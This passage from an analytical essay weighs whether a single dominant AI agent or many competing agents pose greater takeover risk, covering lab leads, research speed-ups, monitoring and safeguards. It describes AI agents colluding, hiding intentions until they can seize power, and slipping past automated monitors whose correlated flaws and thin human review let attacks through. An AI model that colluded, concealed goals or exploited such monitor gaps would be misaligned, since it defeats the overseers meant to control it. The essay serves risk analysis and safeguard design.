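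Concentrated computing power could also protect a lead. Lifland relied on this when he argued that systems inside the leading companies would soon overtake one that had escaped. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports in *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's chips provide about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold. A company that heavily outspent its rivals for a year could therefore gain a much larger share of the world's supply.

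### Reasons to expect rivals to stay close

No company has kept a long lead recently. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). From February 2024 to mid-2026, the top model changed 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These figures are for models, and a company may lead for longer than any of its models does. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro comes directly after its o3 on Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models.

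Public votes on the quality of models' answers also show a close race. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. On that scale, a 22-point gap means people would prefer the first company's answer to the fourth's about 53 percent of the time. But these votes are weak evidence of a model's skill at research or hacking.

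Epoch AI found that models anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, so the real gap is probably wider. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cyber tasks, which matter more for a takeover than an average over all subjects. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

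Rivals can also catch up by copying, as Critch and Krueger expected. McCandlish's reason for secrecy supports their view, since a roadmap is only worth hiding if others could follow it. Stealing a model's weights would be faster still, because the rival would have the leader's system without having to understand how its developers built it.

Physical bottlenecks could slow the leader. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that predictions of nanotechnology and other futuristic inventions often consider only how capable AI will become, without seriously analysing how hard the inventions are to build. This is compatible with METR's work, which looked for bottlenecks in AI research, because a takeover might also need factories. Epoch AI also found that models playing a complex board game repeatedly showed little sign of learning from experience. An agent with that weakness would struggle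 with something as unfamiliar as a takeover, although the test dates from July 2026 and newer models may do better.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a mathematical reason for doubt. It argues that it is harder than recent economic models suggest for growth to head to infinity at a fixed date, and that growth can be faster than exponential without doing this. Much depends on the *generation time*, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes.

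Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and the first takes six months to build. If every later generation also takes six months, because training runs and experiments can't be sped up, capability quadruples in a year. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, the build times are 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many generations would fit into a year. No real system could keep that up, but even when capability doubles with every generation, rivals can have plenty of time to respond or almost none, depending on how long each generation takes.

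### Reconciling the two sets of evidence

If Anthropic alone had progressed at 1.9 times the ordinary pace for a year, it would have gained about 11 months of ordinary progress on its rivals. The public rankings up to mid-2026 show no such gap. Either the rivals sped up too, or much of the gain is in models Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The top public score on Epoch AI's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. But thezvi also quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have stronger models than those they release. If several companies do, outsiders cannot tell which is ahead.

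METR's figure could also be wrong. Its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's wider range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet measured progress less than doubled. They may have exaggerated, or much of the research may involve steps that faster workers cannot speed up, such as waiting for experiments. Readers cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

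Even so, the evidence has shifted quickly. In July 2025, some experts still saw AI's help with research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. The report covers a workshop whose participants disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. By November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

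Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on the future models it expected rather than its current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

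An expert who thought a dominant agent unlikely because AI would not speed up AI research should therefore raise their estimate, but one who thought so because competitors would keep up has much less reason to.

### How a four-month lead could grow

Suppose a company is four months ahead of its closest rival when its AI becomes good enough to make research five times faster. The rival needs four months to reach the same point and speed up too. By then the leader has made 5 × 4 = 20 months of progress at the ordinary pace, so its lead has grown from four months to 20. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, 20 months of progress is about 23 points, nearly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

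If the rival copies the method after one month, the leader has made five months of progress and the rival one. A four-month lead has then grown to eight months, and it stays there if both now work five times faster. The general formula is:

lead = starting lead + (speed − 1) × months until the rival speeds up

| When the rival speeds up | Leader is 2 times faster | Leader is 5 times faster | Leader is 10 times faster |
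|---|---|---|---|
| After one month, by copying | 5 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| After four months, unaided | 8 months | 20 months | 40 months |

Keeping the method secret is worth 12 months of progress at five times the ordinary speed but only three months at twice the speed, which is close to what METR measured. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The speed-up starts suddenly. METR found that AI's contribution at Anthropic grew over time, and a gradual start would let the rival benefit from weaker AI before it reached the leader's position.
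- The speed stays constant. The leader could run short of chips or ideas, or its research could keep getting faster.
- The rival gets no help from the leader's products. If the leader sells access to its system, the rival can use it for research too.
- A copied method works equally well for the rival. With fewer chips, the rival might become only three times faster, and it would then fall behind by another two months every month.
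- Nobody steals the leader's model, which would cut the lead almost to nothing.
- The leader does not stop for safety checks, and no government makes it stop.

The lead also looks much shorter in calendar time. Once the rival is five times faster, it needs only four months to make 20 months of ordinary progress, which brings it to where the leader was when the rival sped up. The leader's system would have to use its superiority to gain power over everyone else while that superiority lasted.

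That could happen fastest in hacking. In June 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to Epoch AI. An attacker who had such a model first could have exploited flaws like these. But a lead can also strengthen defenders, as Anthropic's partners used their early access to find and fix bugs. There is no comparable evidence that a lead of some months would be enough to defeat armies.

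### From a leading company to a dominant agent

A company can be far ahead without any of its agents being dominant. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Unless such agents shared a goal closely enough to count as a single agent, a company with a huge lead would be powerful but would still contain many agents. Evidence about leads therefore mainly helps predict how many companies will matter.

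Christiano, who had doubted that one project would suddenly pull far ahead, became more worried in 2026. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His warning is about how soon people might lose control, which could be to one agent or to many.

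On current evidence, a world with several strong developers is more likely than one with a single dominant system, but a catastrophe caused by a dominant system could still be more likely than one involving many agents. Suppose an expert gives a world with strong rivals a 90 percent probability and a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, and a world with a dominant system a 10 percent probability and a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then 2.7 percent from the first world and 3 percent from the second. The likelihood ratings in the 2022 survey were higher for the many-agent conditions, but they bear mainly on how probable a world with strong rivals is. The comparison depends just as much on how dangerous each world would be.

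### Whether many agents would keep one another in check

The main reason to expect a world of many agents to be safer is that an agent trying to seize power would threaten all the others, which could resist it or warn people. They would have a further motive to do so if, as Assadi argues, systems that expect stronger successors benefit from property rights that also protect humans.

Companies already use automated systems to check their agents. At Anthropic, a monitor examines every action on the main internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the most serious cases.

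The arrangement depends heavily on the monitors, because people see only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 and would struggle to notice if the monitors sided with the agents or all missed the same things. Suppose three monitors each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same attack only once in a thousand. If half of each monitor's mistakes come from a shared flaw, all three miss about one attack in twenty, which is fifty times as often.

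There is evidence for both problems. In 2025 experiments with simulated markets, language models acting as rival sellers kept prices up together, especially when they could exchange messages. Researchers also found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In the Hugging Face incident, agents helped one another on a far larger scale, although nearly all were copies of one model. At least one agent refused to take part, but refusing is a weaker check than stopping the others or raising the alarm.

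One reply is that collusion is fragile, because a larger group is more likely to include an agent that would gain by exposing the rest. Developers can reward agents for exposing others, restrict communication between them, and choose monitors from different companies. An older, weaker monitor, such as Agent-3 in the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, may be less able to plot, although it will miss more. These measures would help, but agents can coordinate without messages, and models trained on similar data may have similar flaws even if different companies built them.

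A more serious difficulty is that AI systems could restrain one another without protecting people, as the organizations that divide up the Earth do in Critch's fast story. Mutual checks also work better against a sudden grab for power than against people gradually losing power, because no agent has an obvious reason to stop a trend that benefits them all. An expert who expects strong checks should therefore lower their probability for the single-agent scenario more than for a slow loss of control.

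### Warning time, reversibility and who could intervene

A single agent would probably give little warning just before it took power, because it would hide its intentions until it was strong. The conditions for its rise might be visible earlier, such as one company's research speeding up and its lead growing. But measuring them takes time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. If research were going five times faster, those weeks would cover more than a year of ordinary progress, and METR's report would be far out of date by the time it was finished.

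Scenarios with many agents can come with years of warning or almost none. Gradual disempowerment would leave plenty of signs, but people would disagree about what they meant, and many would be profiting from the trend. A flash war could be over before anyone understood that it had begun. Planners have to prepare for both, so the average warning time for many-agent scenarios is of little use to them.

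A single agent's takeover cannot be reversed once the agent has a decisive strategic advantage. Before then, shutting down one system might remove the whole danger. With many agents, individual failures are often reversible, as in the 2010 flash crash, when prices largely recovered the same day. But people may be unable to reverse their dependence on the agents. A country whose power grid, banks and hospitals all ran on AI could not switch it off without badly harming itself.

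Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that appears only in certain contexts from misalignment that pervades a model. The pervasive kind is closer to the single-agent scenario because every copy of the model would have it. Anthropic thinks it "very unlikely" that its current models have severe pervasive misalignment it has not detected. If they do, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, whereas it considers them "likely" to succeed against most threats from context-dependent misalignment within the company. Anthropic is judging its own products, but its assessment fits the common view that a unified adversary is less likely and harder to stop.

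The staff of the company that built a single agent would be best placed to stop it, but they might be few and under pressure to continue. Outsiders could help only if they knew what was happening. METR, for example, could examine Anthropic's models only because the company invited it. If there were many agents, far more people could act against them, including businesses, courts, regulators and the operators of markets and power grids, but each could stop only some of the agents.

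A single powerful agent is not always worse than many. Failures involving many agents range from higher petrol prices to extinction, so they do less harm on average than failures involving one, but the worst are just as bad. A single dominant agent could also spare the few resources needed to keep people alive, while agents in fierce enough competition might not be able to.

### Which safeguards help

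Some safeguards reduce the danger from a single powerful agent but increase the danger from many, or the reverse. Protecting a leading company's model from theft keeps it away from careless users but also preserves the company's lead. Giving rivals the model would shrink that lead but increase the number of powerful agents.

Slowing down avoids this conflict if all the leading developers do it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary global slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and US President Donald Trump disagreed, The Indian Express reports. If only some developers slowed down, a company that carried on could gain the lead the others feared.

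| Safeguard | Effect on the danger from one agent | Effect on the danger from many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each model before its developer uses or sells it | Reduces it, unless the model hides its goals | Reduces it slightly, because tests of one model miss what groups do |
| Outside measurement of how much AI speeds up research | Reduces it by revealing a growing lead | Reduces it slightly by showing how much time is left |
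| Monitors from different developers | Reduces it | Reduces it, especially where agents share flaws |
| Limits on messages between agents | Reduces it if the agent consists of many copies | Reduces it, except where agents collude without messages |
| Manual backups and automatic pauses in markets, power grids and weapons | Reduces it only before the agent is dominant | Reduces it by stopping failures from spreading |
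| Liability for companies whose agents do damage | Reduces it slightly, since no court could act after a takeover | Reduces it |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Mixed: makes escape harder but preserves the lead | Reduces it by limiting who has powerful agents |
| Sharing the best models widely | Reduces it by shrinking the lead | Increases it |
| Merging advanced projects into one | Increases it by removing rivals | Reduces it by ending the race |
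| A slowdown by all leading developers | Reduces it, unless one continues in secret | Reduces it |
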